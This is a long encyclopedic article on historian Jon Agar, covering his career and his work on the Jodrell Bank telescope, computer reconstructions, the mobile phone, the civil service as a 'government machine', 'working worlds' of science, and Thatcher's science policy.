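# Jon Agar, historian of computing, science policy and the British state

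## Education, posts and early work

Jon Agar is a historian of modern science and technology, and Professor of Science and Technology Studies at University College London (UCL). Science and technology studies (STS) examines how science and technology work as social, historical and political activities. In a Lab News interview from about 2012, *There's no story quite like our own*, Agar described the field as a crossroads where the history and philosophy of science meet the study of how present-day science is organised, is funded and gains a public.

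Agar has written on a radio telescope, the civil service, the mobile phone, the science policy of Margaret Thatcher's governments and a 1973 report on artificial intelligence. Most of this work concerns the British state as a funder, regulator and user of science, and he usually draws on the state's own files. He often discusses the research councils, the British public bodies that distribute government money for research. Much of his material concerns scientists' efforts to persuade these councils and the ministries around them.

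### Career and editorships

Agar took a BA in mathematics at Cambridge in 1990 and a doctorate in the history of science at the University of Kent in 1994, according to a bookseller's biography, Thuprai's *Jon Agar*. From 1994 to 2001 he ran the National Archive for the History of Computing at Manchester; the catalogue Open Library lists him as its director. The archive, now called the History of Computing Collection, holds the records of the university's computer scientists and of national computing bodies and companies, according to the University of Manchester's *Computing heritage at Manchester*.

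By September 2009 Agar was in UCL's Department of Science and Technology Studies, and he was a senior lecturer there at the time of the 2012 interview. By March 2021 he was professor and co-head of the department, the titles its podcast, WeAreSTS, used when it broadcast one of his lectures. The Science Museum's author note *Jon Agar*, for a January 2023 journal article, lists the same titles.

Agar edited the *British Journal for the History of Science* (BJHS), a journal of the British Society for the History of Science (BSHS), for five years. He took over from Simon Schaffer with the September 2009 issue, and two UCL colleagues, Joe Cain and Hasok Chang, joined him as associate editors. In their first editorial, Agar, Cain and Chang (2009) asked for articles that would matter to large parts of the discipline even when the topic was narrow. "We like big arguments backed up by evidence," they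 wrote. They promised to name topics that historians were neglecting, and they insisted that the "British" in the title implied no preference for British people or British things. They also supported Schaffer's campaign against the European Reference Index for the Humanities, a scheme for ranking journals, although it would have placed the BJHS in the top rank. Charlotte Sleigh succeeded Agar in September 2014, according to the BSHS's *BJHS preview issue 3 2019* (2019).

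He then became the first editor of *BJHS Themes*, which the society and Cambridge University Press set up as the first fully open-access journal in the field. Learned societies had reason to be wary of open access because, as Agar explained in a post for the publisher, *Dipping a toe into the water of open access*, journal income often pays for their conferences and for postgraduates' research travel. A legacy, the Wheeler bequest, made the journal possible. The money had to go towards building a library, and the society decided that an open-access journal was a sensible modern way to meet that condition. *BJHS Themes* would publish one edited collection a year, at no charge to readers or authors. Agar's job was to run an open competition for each issue and see the winning proposal into print. The first winner, which he announced on the Cambridge University Press blog, was a collection on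 science and technology in twentieth-century China and India, edited by Jahnavi Phalkey and Tong Lam.

The Royal Society awarded him its 2016 Wilkins-Bernal-Medawar Medal, and he gave the prize lecture there in April 2017. The award is for excellence in the history of science, the philosophy of science or the social function of science, which had separate lectures until the society combined them in 2007 (Bournemouth University, *Call for nominations Wilkins Bernal Medawar lecture*, 2017). The Lecture List's notice of his lecture, *The curious history of curiosity-driven research*, cited his research on military technology, the origins of computing, astronomy, surveillance and public engagement with science.

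### The telescope at Jodrell Bank

Agar's first subject was the Mark 1 radio telescope at Jodrell Bank in Cheshire, a fully steerable dish 250 feet across. Manchester University astronomers led by Bernard Lovell brought it into use in 1957. Agar published an article on the telescope's construction, *Making a meal of the big dish*, in 1994, the year of his doctorate, and a book in 1998.

In *Science and Spectacle* (1998), he argued that scientists, officials and ministers made the telescope into a national symbol, presenting it differently to different audiences to gain money and control. The historian Sean Johnston set out the steps of this argument in his review *A big dish tastefully presented* (1999).

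The astronomers first sought money from the research councils and the Department of Scientific and Industrial Research (DSIR), a government department that also paid for university science, and they adjusted their case to the politics of the day. Mapping the expansion of the universe impressed funders more than tracking meteor showers did. So did a possible military use, which also influenced the telescope's design. Early changes allowed the dish to work at wavelengths of 10 centimetres or less, short enough to pick up radar signals as well as the 21-centimetre radiation of hydrogen. Because the dish could point anywhere in the sky, it could potentially be used for distant early warning until the coastal radar network was complete.

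These choices were expensive. Agar's notes to *Making a meal of the big dish* record that a heavier dish needed a stronger mount, which increased the structure's weight from 900 to 1,177 tons and brought the cost at that stage to £445,046. The military claim had some substance, because no instrument surpassed the telescope's sensitivity until the Fylingdales warning radars came into operation in 1963, but Johnston described the project as essentially academic. The files are good evidence of how the astronomers sold the telescope, but weaker evidence that its purpose was defence.

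The DSIR wanted a prestigious project. In June 1951 Ben Lockspeiser of the DSIR compared the telescope with Brookhaven, the American national laboratory, in a letter to the University Grants Committee, which passed government money to universities. The comparison raises an awkward question that runs through Agar's account, whether a university was the right home for a national facility. Agar read the official papers closely, including a minute sheet with "So was I" pencilled on it by the committee's chairman, Sir Edward Hale.

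Publicity for the telescope began before it worked. *The Inquisitive Giant*, a £10,000 film meant to advertise British science abroad, appeared in 1957, but Agar cites a script from December 1954. Lovell, the chief engineer Charles Husband, the DSIR and the Foreign Office all disputed its accuracy. The early script is very direct evidence for the claim that people manufactured the symbol, because it described a triumph well before there was one. In 1957 the staff rushed to get the telescope ready to track Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and this brought enormous publicity.

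Much of the rest of the book is about protecting the telescope from radio interference. A radio telescope collects very faint signals, and Cheshire's car ignitions, electric fences, newly electrified railway line and expanding power grid were producing more and more radio noise, while emergency services and aircraft navigation were taking up frequencies. In December 1953 Lord Salisbury, a senior minister, warned the Postmaster General, Lord De La Warr, that the government would "look ridiculous politically" if it paid for the telescope and then let other transmissions spoil it. De La Warr answered that the astronomers could hardly have picked a worse site. Agar opens his chapter *Screening Science* (1998) with this exchange. In it he treats the observatory as an arrangement of space, with a quiet centre where the research happened and an organisation around it that protected the quiet and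 decided who could come in. He stops short of calling space the determining factor in how the observatory worked.

To keep the telescope free of radio noise, the astronomers had to control what their neighbours did. Manchester's surplus population was moving into the surrounding countryside, and Lovell opposed new building there using pen-recorder traces of noise that he attributed to cars at a nearby pub. Only radio astronomers could make much sense of the traces, which gave the astronomers authority in planning disputes. Gentlemen's agreements between Manchester University, Cheshire County Council, the Department of the Environment and the Science Research Council (SRC), which funded most British university science in the early 1970s, kept most disturbing activities more than six miles away. That distance seems to have been based more on the locations of towns and villages than on physics.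 In the 1960s and 1970s the astronomers even tried to control microwave ovens in Cheshire kitchens. Agar compares this with the anthropologist Mary Douglas's work on pollution, arguing that the astronomers treated the noise as a pollutant because it threatened the order of their data.

Johnston found the chapters on funding, spectacle and interference very convincing. He complained mildly that the public hardly appears except as Lovell saw it, sorted into types of visitor or writing crank letters after Sputnik. This is a real gap in a book about spectacle. It arises because the ministry and observatory files record how officials and astronomers saw the public, but very little of what the public thought.

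Agar also says little about the science. David Edge and Michael Mulkay had already explained the rise of British radio astronomy, in *Astronomy Transformed* (1976), through the astronomers' social groupings and the problem of identifying radio sources in the sky. Agar sympathised with their approach but wanted to include many more social bodies. Readers still need Edge and Mulkay to understand why research groups made their technical choices, so Johnston thought Agar's version most satisfying in combination with the earlier ones. When UNESCO made Jodrell Bank a World Heritage site in July 2019, Purdon (2019), in *Jodrell Bank*, remarked that people still acknowledged its cultural impact less widely than its scientific importance.

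### Rebuilding the "first computers"

While Agar was running the computing archive, engineers elsewhere in Manchester were building a replica of the university's Small-Scale Experimental Machine, nicknamed the Baby, which no longer existed. On 21 June 1948, the Baby had run the world's first stored program (one held in the machine's own electronic memory). The replica was ready for the fiftieth anniversary in June 1998 and was the centrepiece of a summer of events described in the University of Manchester's *Rebuilding the Baby*.

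Agar's article *Digital patina* came out in September 1998. By then, groups in several parts of the world had rebuilt machines with some claim to be the first computer, and he asked what this activity reveals about people's relations with the past. He drew on David Lowenthal, whose *The Past is a Foreign Country* (1985) is about how later generations use and remake what they inherit. He looked at rebuilt siege engines and boats as well as computers, and suggested that historians of technology should distinguish two modes of history, one centred on texts and the other aimed at recapturing the spirit of a past time.

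The difference is clear with the Baby. A historian working from texts makes claims that another document can overturn. People who rebuild a machine want to watch it run, and a replica could satisfy them and the veterans they consult without adding to the written record. But the two modes mix in practice. The University of Manchester's *Motivations for reconstructions*, the rebuilders' own account, explains that they had to work from surviving papers and spoken recollections, and that they valued the chance to question the pioneers while it was still possible. Agar's contrast therefore separates the aims of the two kinds of history better than it separates their methods.

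Rebuilding a computer can also support a claim to have been first. Leach (1998), in *Boffin is proud to have his Baby back*, reported on the replica under a line about reminding the world that Manchester had done it first. The German rival is the engineer Konrad Zuse's Z3. According to *The Reconstructions of Konrad Zuse's Z3 Computer* (2026), Zuse's company built the first Z3 replica to support his claims to patents and priority, while the makers of later ones cared more about technical research, museum display or teaching. Some replicas used modern relays and electronic controls, so they reproduced the machine's logic but not its original materials. This fits Agar's approach well, since a historian can learn something from each replica about the people who wanted it. The replicas cannot settle which machine was first, because that depends on the definition. The Z3 is usually claimed to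 be the first working, freely programmable, fully automatic binary computer, while the claim for the Baby is about the stored program.

### The mobile phone

*Constant Touch* appeared in 2003, the same year as *The Government Machine*, Agar's history of the civil service and its machines. It is a much lighter book, written for general readers, with under 180 small pages and no footnotes. In it, Agar takes a hammer to his old Siemens phone to see what is inside, then describes how engineers and companies put such phones together in different national settings in the United States, Europe and the Far East. A second edition followed in 2012.

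Mobile phones compete for a limited number of radio frequencies, a problem that would have been familiar to the astronomers at Jodrell Bank. In 1947 D. H. Ring of Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company, saw that many callers could share the same frequencies if each transmitter covered only a small area, or cell. The network then has to hand a call over whenever the caller moves from one cell to the next. About half a century passed before most people in rich countries had a mobile phone. Agar's book, as summarised in the London Review of Books' *Short Cuts*, explains that batteries had to become smaller and more powerful, and governments had to break up and privatise state-owned telephone systems. Agar also discusses the materials used in phones, including tantalum, a metal whose clandestine trade helped to sustain the civil war in the Democratic Republic of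 Congo.

Agar argues more broadly that users made the mobile phone what it became. Companies first sold it as a business tool, and customers turned it into a way to keep up with friends. Harkin's newspaper review, *Constant Touch* (2003), picked out some of the stages: a set built for the Duke of Edinburgh in the early 1950s, the yuppie's accessory of around 1990, and then the mobiles that organisers of illegal raves used to outwit the police. Agar links the phone's popularity to a shift in political values since the 1960s, from centralised hierarchies towards loose horizontal networks.

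This last step is the weakest. The communication theorist Colin Cherry had made a similar case for the fixed telephone network, which Agar treats as rigid. If both networks suit the same values, those values do not explain why people took to the newer one. Harkin enjoyed the book but thought Agar was better on technology than on politics and had little to say about privacy or what it means to be always within reach. *Constant Touch* is not based on an archive, as Agar's work on Jodrell Bank is, and this is most noticeable where he generalises about culture.

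Agar is more reliable on institutions. Daniel Garcia-Swartz and Martin Campbell-Kelly have since written a full economic history of the mobile phone industry, *Cellular*, which covers the first four generations of the technology. As a review in Inside Story points out, the first mobile licences in the 1980s gave governments a convenient opportunity to introduce competitors to telephone companies that were still mostly state-owned.

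## The computer as a product of government

Agar gives the state a much larger part in the history of the computer than in that of the mobile phone, which governments influenced through licences and radio frequencies. He first set out the idea in *Turing and the Universal Machine* (2001), a short popular book, and developed it in *The Government Machine* (2003), which is more than 550 pages long and draws heavily on Whitehall files.

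### The universal machine

Most machines do one job, but in 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary "universal machine" that could do the work of any other calculating machine if given a coded description of that machine. The stored program, which the Manchester Baby first ran in 1948, made the idea practical. A stored-program computer can switch from payroll to ballistics without rewiring when someone loads new instructions.

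Agar asks what sort of society would want a universal machine. According to a review of the book on the website Simply Charly, he finds a clue in the large organisations of the nineteenth century, where clerks did repetitive, specialised work and managers did more general work. Much of the book is a familiar history of computing, from Charles Babbage's engines through the American census of 1890 to the Second World War. In the last chapter Agar turns to money and the state. Inventors since Babbage had struggled to get funding. Meanwhile the authorities, who wanted people to trust a growing government, presented the civil service as a machine that was neutral, efficient and fit for any task. Agar concludes that the universal machine is "made like the world", because it gives material form to bureaucracy and managerial capitalism.

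Agar had good reason to look beyond the inventors. The story of an invention explains only the first machine, not why somebody found each later copy useful. Turing's mathematics, for example, cannot explain why a government department would buy a computer.

### From clockwork to clerks

*The Government Machine* begins with metaphors for the state, which Toni Weller summarises in a 2005 review in the *Journal of Documentation*. Political writers had compared the state to clockwork, but by the late eighteenth century they were turning to images of liberal balance, and in the nineteenth century to the machine. The first two images reflected a real engineering difference. Shalizi's *Politics and Pendula*, a review of Otto Mayr's book on early automatic machinery, distinguishes devices that run through a fixed sequence, such as clocks, from feedback devices such as thermostats, which respond to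 events and keep some quantity steady. A balanced state should therefore mostly correct itself, without the clockmaker that a clockwork state needs. Industrial society did not correct itself as well as the economists had hoped. Brown (2013), in the long review article *Machinations*, explains that the machine image then moved from society as a whole to the government that had to deal with the consequences.

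Charles Trevelyan, the permanent head of the Treasury, turned the image into an administrative scheme. From 1848 he sat on 15 inquiries into government departments, according to PoliticsHome (2024), and became fixated on dividing the clerks into a higher class from the best universities to do "intellectual" work and a lower class for the "mechanical" work. His 1854 report on the civil service, written with Stafford Northcote, centred on this division and on replacing patronage with competitive examinations. Agar reads the report as a response to public distrust, since officials who followed rules and owed nothing to the party in power would look impartial.

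Victorians used "mechanical" for any routine or manual work, so Trevelyan need not have had an engine in mind. The structure he left behind is better evidence than his wording. More than a century later, *The Civil Service* (1968), the report of the Fulton Committee's official inquiry, described the service as still fundamentally the product of Northcote and Trevelyan's philosophy. It also mentioned an administrator's experience of "the government machine" without explaining the phrase.

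Agar next discusses the statisticians, the first big example of what he calls an expert movement, a group inside or around government whose authority rests on its expertise. Reformers used statistics to demand changes, and governments then used them to justify and manage the changes they made. Brown thought Agar had said relatively little about how the social sciences developed in response to the problems of governing an industrial country.

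### Registers and punched cards

Early in the twentieth century, British officials kept many separate lists of people; the social reformer Beatrice Webb counted eighteen. Agar examines three schemes for one central register and explains why each failed.

He also wrote for policymakers about national registers while Tony Blair's government was proposing identity cards. *Identity cards in Britain* (2005) compared the two registers that Britain had already tried. In 1915 the cabinet was quarrelling over conscription and wanted to know how many men were available. The first register showed that there were 1,413,900 in England and Wales. Ministers then quickly lost interest in it, and people mislaid their cards.

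Sylvanus Vivian, who designed the second register, had watched this happen. He concluded that a card needed "parasitic vitality", meaning that people would keep it only if they needed it for something else. From 1939 they needed it to renew their ration books. A central office near Southport held forty million registrations in 7,000 books, and staff processed them by hand. Vivian left the date of birth off the card so that officials could ask for it when they suspected a bearer and check the answer against the register. The government had introduced the system for three purposes, but eleven years later 39 agencies were using the records. When civil servants reviewed it, they found it cost £800,000 a year and saved between £522,000 and £722,000.

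The register ended in 1952, and Britain returned to a set of overlapping partial registers that few people objected to. Agar (2001) called this a historic compromise in *A tool to fight bigamy, not terrorism*. The Institute for Government later drew on his work in an explainer on identity cards, which repeats the lesson that the public will accept a card if it has a clear purpose and is linked to something they need.

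This history supports Agar's view that organisation matters more than equipment. But it also poses a problem for him, because if the state could register forty million people on paper, its demand for information did not by itself make the computer necessary.

Punched cards were an intermediate step. A clerk recorded each person's details as holes in a card, and a machine sorted and counted the cards. Americans developed the method, and it reached British offices in the early twentieth century, when the demand for facts about the population was overwhelming the existing ways of collecting them. The First World War increased the pressure. In 1916 Major Sidney George Partridge urged "the replacement of the human agent by the mechanical" as far as possible in any organisation.

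### An information war

Agar calls the Second World War an information war. He describes Bletchley Park, the government's codebreaking centre, as an industrial enterprise with a fine division of labour, and plays down the role of its handful of geniuses. Its staff compiled huge registers of German scientific and technical terms. They modified punched-card equipment, of a kind already familiar in government offices, to search the registers quickly. Colossus, an electronic codebreaking machine added at the very end of 1943, was only one part of this system.

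Air defence worked in a similar way. In a 2021 interview for The Santiago Boys, a project on computing in Salvador Allende's Chile, Agar traced it to the First World War, when a network of observers watched for Zeppelins and reported to a central hub. Radar added new sensors to this kind of network. The reports were too numerous and often inconsistent, so staff in filter rooms, between the sensors and the commanders, reduced them to a standard form. Operations rooms then showed a drastically simplified picture of the battle. The techniques came from offices and commerce, and included the stock ticker, the filing system and the printed form.

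The simplified picture also gave operational researchers, the scientists who advised commanders on how to use their forces, something to analyse in place of the war itself. In one case they found that crews sank more U-boats when they spent more time maintaining their aircraft and less time searching.

Agar therefore dates the information system to wartime radar, before the electronic computer, and in the interview he called radar the foundation of today's systems. Brown accepts that Bletchley's organisation gave rise to Colossus, but sees no necessary causal connection between the air defence rooms and the computers that did similar work in the Cold War. He also points out that Agar says more about the government's attempt to run a wartime economy on data than about how well it succeeded.

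### The Treasury, privacy and the contractors

The Treasury's Organisation and Methods group, which studied how departments did their paperwork, was the main promoter of office machines from the 1940s. The most likely supporters of the machines were executive officers, who could raise their status by mastering them. The generalists one level above, at the top of the service, were seldom enthusiastic. The Treasury backed mechanisation largely because it offered a way to supervise other departments. Several of the reformers were amateur actors and once staged scenes of office drudgery to convince their superiors that a machine could do much of the work.

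This is the most original part of the book, and it complicates the usual complaint about Whitehall, made by the Fulton Committee, that the service still ran on "the philosophy of the amateur" and gave its specialists too little authority. Agar found technical reformers at work just below the level the committee criticised. These reformers could be dismissive of outsiders. In the 2021 interview, Agar said that officials were sceptical of management consultants partly because they believed they had their own experts. The interviewer recalled an exchange Agar had found in which two civil servants called Stafford Beer, a well-known management consultant, a charlatan.

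By the late 1960s the machine image was frightening people. Cold War fiction had already made the computer that takes over the world familiar, and now critics worried about government databases. Agar asks why this happened then, when the state had long collected personal information. Part of his answer is that people's fears had shifted from threats to groups to threats to the individual. As Weller reports, Agar says that changes in public trust led to computerisation, just as distrust had led the Victorians to present their clerks as a machine. This reverses the traditional explanation, that a bigger and more mechanised government caused the alarm.

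That is hard to reconcile with his own chapter on the Treasury, where the motives he documents are control over other departments and the ambitions of executive officers. Trust better explains how governments presented their machinery to the public than why officials wanted computers.

In the last decades of the century, departments handed more and more of their computing to private companies. Agar argues that they lost their own expertise and came to depend on contractors, which helps to explain why government computer projects became notorious for overspending. The thirty-year rule still closed the files for this period, so he relied heavily on the work of other scholars, especially Helen Margetts. He recognised the problem, but the chapter is less secure than the ones before it.

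### A clerk and a Turing machine

Agar's boldest claim is that the general-purpose computer is the "apotheosis", or perfected form, of the civil servant. Penguin Random House's description of the book includes both this claim and the idea that officials were components of a general-purpose "government machine".

Suppose, for example, that a clerk numbering ration books has to write the number after 1299. Under the written rules, the clerk starts with the right-hand digit. If it is a 9, the clerk writes 0 and moves one place to the left. If it is any other digit, the clerk replaces it with the next one up and stops. The clerk therefore changes each 9 to 0, then the 2 to 3, which gives 1300.

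A Turing machine can do the same job. It has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a table of rules:

| Symbol the head reads | Symbol it writes | What it does next |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | Moves one square left and applies the table again |
| 0 to 8 | The next digit up | Stops |
| Blank | 1 | Stops |

The last row is for numbers such as 999, where the clerk runs out of digits. A more complicated job would need several sets of rules, which Turing called states, so that the machine could keep track of how far it had got. The machine resembles a clerk because Turing worked it out by analysing what a person does when calculating on paper, and "computer" was his word for that person.

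A machine with only this table can do nothing but count. A universal machine can read the table from its tape and carry it out, then read a different table and do a different job. No individual clerk in Trevelyan's scheme had that versatility. The generalists provided it while the clerks followed rules, so the computer resembles the whole service more than it resembles any one civil servant.

Clerks also did useful things that nobody had written down. Agar tells of a man who applied for a ration book and came back a fortnight later with a second identity card in another name. An alert clerk recognised him. Reformers wanted the civil service to look like a machine, but real offices often depended on staff who noticed more than the rules required.

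### Cause, metaphor or parallel development

Agar's claim could mean that bureaucracy caused the computer, that people thought about both in the same terms, or only that the two developed side by side.

To show that government shaped the computer, a historian would need evidence that designers copied the organisation of offices or built what officials asked for. Bletchley is the best case, but its Colossus was not a universal machine with a stored program. Turing proposed such a machine, the Automatic Computing Engine, to the government's National Physical Laboratory in 1945. Hicks (2009), in *Compiling Inequalities*, a dissertation on computing in the British public sector, quotes Turing's aim of eliminating "all that is done by the normal human operator". But he meant someone running calculating machinery, and neither this phrase nor his father's job in the Indian Civil Service shows that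 he was thinking of Whitehall.

The British civil service was not a necessary cause of the computer. Konrad Zuse in Germany and Howard Aiken in the United States built important early machines in countries that had no Northcote-Trevelyan report. In Britain, the Lyons tea-shop company had a computer working on its stock and payroll in 1951. Agar's earlier wording, in his book on Turing, fits these cases better, because bureaucracy and managerial capitalism also existed in companies and foreign governments.

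The case for a shared metaphor is much stronger. It requires people who described offices as machines and then acted on that idea, and Agar gives many examples, from Trevelyan to Partridge to the Treasury's amateur actors. The historian Michael Mahoney, in an endorsement reproduced by the bookseller IberLibro, wrote that the "machinery of government" changed from a metaphor into a guiding force. Brown uses Agar's distinction between discursive mechanisation, in which people describe and organise work as if it were mechanical, and material mechanisation, in which they start using machines. The discursive kind came first. Brown explains that people usually adopt an invention because it helps with something they already do, so in hindsight offices can seem to have been adapting to a machine that did not yet exist.

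Paul Ceruzzi, a curator at the Smithsonian's National Air and Space Museum, preferred the most modest reading. In *A Big Brother's dream machine* (Times Higher Education, 2004), he wrote that British government became more machine-like while, "in tandem", others invented and sold machines to process its statistics. This reading requires only that the two developments happened at the same time, which Agar certainly shows, but it also explains the least.

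Ceruzzi's review was warm, mainly because Agar had taken the computer out of its specialist niche. Standard histories begin with wartime calculation, in America with firing tables for guns and in Britain with intercepted German radio traffic. Agar accepts both stories and places them within a longer history of handling information. Ceruzzi called the electronic computer another link in an unbroken chain, but noted that, unlike the older tabulators, it can change what it does based on results it has already computed. The wartime histories explain this real break better than Agar does, though he better explains why so much work was ready for the computer once it existed. Weller also found the argument convincing, and wished only that Agar had acknowledged how much of it belonged to information science.

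### The women who worked the machines

Hicks made the more serious criticism that Agar had shown how management experts used automation to centralise control, but had not looked closely at the differences among the workers below them, above all between men and women. By the 1930s women held almost all the jobs in the civil service's machine grades. Employers had described women's office work as mechanical to separate it from the "intellectual" work of male clerks. When the government granted equal pay in 1954, it left out the machine grades, arguing that work done almost entirely by women was worth less.

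The civil servants whose work the computer took over were often young women on low pay, in jobs that their superiors hardly counted as real office work. Women made early gains as computer operators and programmers. But once officials decided that computers were important to running government, they reserved the work for executive-level staff. Many of these staff had no experience of computing, and there was evidence that the machine workers were better suited to the work.

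Hicks argues that this squandered the skills the government most needed, and that the government's forced merger of the British computer makers in 1968 made things worse. This competes with Agar's account of how Whitehall lost its expertise, which blames contracting out in the last decades of the century. Much of the damage Hicks describes happened earlier and inside the civil service. Both could be right. A department that had already driven away its trained operators had more reason to hire a contractor, so contracting out may have been partly a result of the shortage that Agar blames on it.

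## How science relates to practical problems

In *The Government Machine*, Agar treated the computer as an answer to the problems of running a state. *Science in the Twentieth Century and Beyond* (2012) extends this idea to most of modern science. The book, about 600 pages long, draws together the work of many other historians. The Economist called it ambitious in *How the 20th century influenced the evolution of science* (2012).

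### Working worlds

The book's central idea is the "working world", an arena of human projects that generates problems for science to work on. Reviews in History lists four main working worlds: technological systems, the mobilisation of fighting forces, civil administration and the maintenance of the human body. They overlap, since an army needs radios, clerks and doctors. Agar hoped the idea would help historians move beyond local case studies, which had taught them a lot about particular places but made wider connections hard to see.

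A practical problem is usually too big or messy for scientists to handle directly. In Agar's model, they work instead on a simpler stand-in that they can count, compare or alter, then take the result back to the working world as a possible solution. The Economist's examples of such stand-ins are a field biologist's notes on lemmings, the tracks that muons (short-lived subatomic particles) leave in a cloud chamber, and a computer model of the world's climate.

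The climate model shows how the steps fit together. Governments want to know what more carbon dioxide will do to the climate, but they can't run a controlled experiment on the Earth. Researchers divide the atmosphere and oceans into a grid of boxes, give each box values such as temperature and pressure, and write equations for how heat, air and water move between neighbouring boxes. They run the model once with extra carbon dioxide and once without. The difference between the runs is an estimate of the warming, which goes back to the officials who plan flood defences and power stations. The model loses detail smaller than a box, so modellers have to replace real clouds with a rule about average ones, and a planner who asks about one valley gets an answer about a large region.

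The techniques can become so elaborate that scientists forget their models came from a practical problem. A student who spends three years improving the cloud rule may think of it as a physics problem.

Agar also uses working worlds to explain why scientists took up certain ideas when they did. Gregor Mendel's work on inheritance had little influence for decades, until several biologists rediscovered it in 1900. Agar connects the rediscovery with the demand for more productive crops and livestock, and with eugenic interest in the "good breeding" of people.

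Agar argues that working worlds give scientists problems, money and a reason for other people to care about their results, but also tie research to the purposes of whoever is paying. For the Jodrell Bank astronomers, the telescope's possible use in defence was a selling point, but it also added expense.

Agar later questioned the model himself. He asked how many working worlds there are, how far back they go, and whether any science lies outside them. The last question is the most serious, because if every human project can count as a working world, no discovery could be evidence against the model. The model works less well when a working world makes research possible but is not the source of the research question. In cosmology, for example, astronomers needed ministries to pay for the telescope, but the expansion of the universe was not a problem for any ministry or army.

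Agar leaves the concept rather loose and does not develop it in the book's conclusion. In *Science in the Twentieth Century and Beyond by Jon Agar* (2012), a review for the magazine Philosophy Now, the ethicist Vincent di Norcia argued that science's relationship with technology differs from its relationship with social worlds in who pays, who controls the projects and what happens to the knowledge. Agar does not distinguish the two relationships, which di Norcia thought a significant flaw. The objection is fair. An electricity company and a ministry of defence can both give scientists a problem, but the ministry can also classify the answer. Agar's list of four shows where problems come from, but a historian still has to work out case by case how much control those sources had over the research.

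### Curiosity and its uses

Few scientists of the period would have said they belonged to a working world. The term is an analyst's category, a concept that historians use to explain the past. An actors' category is one that people at the time used themselves. In *What is technology?* (2020), Agar insists that historians keep the two apart. Historians say that people have had technologies since the Palaeolithic, for example, but the word "technology" became common in English only in the second half of the twentieth century. A historian can call a stone axe a technology without implying that its maker had the concept.

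"Curiosity-driven research" is a term used by the people Agar studies, and he made it the subject of his medal lecture at the Royal Society. He gives curiosity a long history and a short one. According to the published version of the lecture, people in the early modern period thought curiosity was a virtue that led to the love of truth, but also a source of error and even personal corruption. By the twentieth century it seemed a simple and innocent motive. The Royal Society's summary (2017) mentions the successful scientists who traced their careers to an irrepressible desire to ask "why?", and Albert Einstein's remark in a private letter of 1952, "I am only passionately curious", which has since become a meme. Agar contrasts this innocence with the messy practical worlds in which twentieth-century science took shape. The short history covers the 1980s, when Thatcher's government adopted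 curiosity as a principle of policy.

Agar's argument can hold even if the scientists were right about their own motives. A physicist may enjoy the work out of curiosity about radio waves, even though the job exists because an air force needs radar.

British scientists still use the phrase "curiosity-driven research" to defend their funding. In *Defending curiosity-driven research*, which The Biologist ran in February 2026, Ian Boyd argued that the public loses trust in researchers who seem to have an interest in the outcome, including an interest in making a tangible impact. He wrote during what Richard Jones, in *UK science policy in transition*, describes as a major shift in government funding towards research that serves ministers' current priorities. But Boyd's examples are whaling, agricultural chemicals and vaccines, which are the kind of practical matters that Agar would assign to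 a working world.

### Science under Thatcher

Agar had first written about Thatcher as a scientist. In *Thatcher, Scientist*, he pieced together her chemistry degree at Oxford and her four years in industry. She did a fourth-year dissertation on the X-ray crystallography of the antibiotic gramicidin, then worked at British Xylonite Plastics and later at Lyons, the tea-shop company.

*Science Policy under Thatcher* (UCL Press, 2019, free to download) covers Margaret Thatcher's whole premiership, from 1979 to 1990. Its subjects include nuclear power, AIDS, the environment, strategic defence and European collaboration. Agar used thousands of government papers, many newly released.

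Agar's book on science policy under Thatcher begins with a protest on 13 January 1986, when more than 1,500 people signed a half-page advertisement in The Times about the decline of British science. A campaigning group, Save British Science, grew out of it. Joyner (2019), in *Science Policy under Thatcher, by Jon Agar*, reports that Agar checked the campaigners' complaint against the figures and found they were right, even though the science budget, which paid for university projects through the research councils, had stayed level in real terms. The government had drastically cut the block grants to universities, and science and engineering departments suffered most. The pound was also weak, so Britain's subscriptions to international bodies, especially the particle physics laboratory CERN, took a growing share of the research councils' money. Ministers seriously considered leaving CERN but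 decided to stay.

Another change concerned patents. Scientists at the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge had developed monoclonal antibodies, which are identical copies of a single antibody and became very valuable in medicine. Thatcher was appalled that the public body responsible for exploiting such inventions had not patented them. In 1984 she told her education secretary, Keith Joseph, that she saw no reason to deny individual researchers the right to develop their own work.

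### The end of near-market funding

In the late 1980s the British government decided that companies should pay for their own near-market research, meaning research close to a commercial product. Earlier in the decade it had been willing to support industrial research, for instance through the Alvey programme in computing.

The decision came out of new bodies at the centre of government. By November 1987, according to Hansard (1987), these included a cabinet committee on the subject, chaired by Thatcher, and an Advisory Council on Science and Technology (ACOST). Agar found that Thatcher hardly spoke to her chief scientific adviser, John Fairclough, for much of his time in the post. George Guise, a former director of the mining company Consolidated Gold Fields who worked in her Policy Unit, mattered most.

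Guise (1988) set out his case in a seven-page briefing for Thatcher before a committee meeting on 25 May 1988. The Thatcher archive released it only in July 2018, less than a year before Agar's book came out. Guise thought government should finance science and industry should finance technology, except where government needed the technology for its own purposes, such as defence. He believed the market would show which companies had spent the right amount on research. He expected industrial research to return to a competitive level as profits recovered, without "cosseting and exhortation" from ministers.

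He did not think basic science could be planned in the same way. Its greatest advances came from unexpected directions, so calculating the economic benefit beforehand was a waste of time. Work that looked useless often proved the most valuable in the long run, and he gave electricity and atomic energy as examples. He suggested that if people called electronics "the quantum physics industry", as they speak of the chemical industry, even readers without a scientific education would see the connection. He also cited Plato's *Republic*, where Glaucon recommends astronomy for its military and navigational uses and Socrates is amused by his fear of recommending useless studies.

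Guise wanted the country to decide what it could afford, to favour fields in which it already led, and to manage the money strictly. He criticised CERN for being wasteful, not for being useless, and called permanent university posts "a visible scandal".

Most of the briefing is a warning to Thatcher that her own officials were still choosing commercial winners. The Science and Engineering Research Council, the successor to the SRC, had doubled its spending on engineering research by cutting pure science, and the education department seemed pleased. The department and ACOST also wanted about 40 new interdisciplinary research centres by 1993, covering about 15 per cent of the work the research councils supported. Guise liked the idea in principle, but he feared "a great new winner picking game masquerading as a new dawn", in which companies would use the centres to get their own near-market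 research done at a discount. He wanted each centre to have a defined purpose and a fixed budget, and to close when the job was finished. His model was Max Perutz, the Cambridge molecular biologist. On this view, good research came from finding an excellent team leader, setting a budget and then not interfering.

Thatcher announced the new policy in a speech to the Royal Society in September 1988. The former science minister David Willetts recalls in *Increased funding can end the longstanding political struggle between pure and applied* that she said commercial development "should mainly be the task of industry" and embraced curiosity-driven science, including CERN, which her government had not much liked before.

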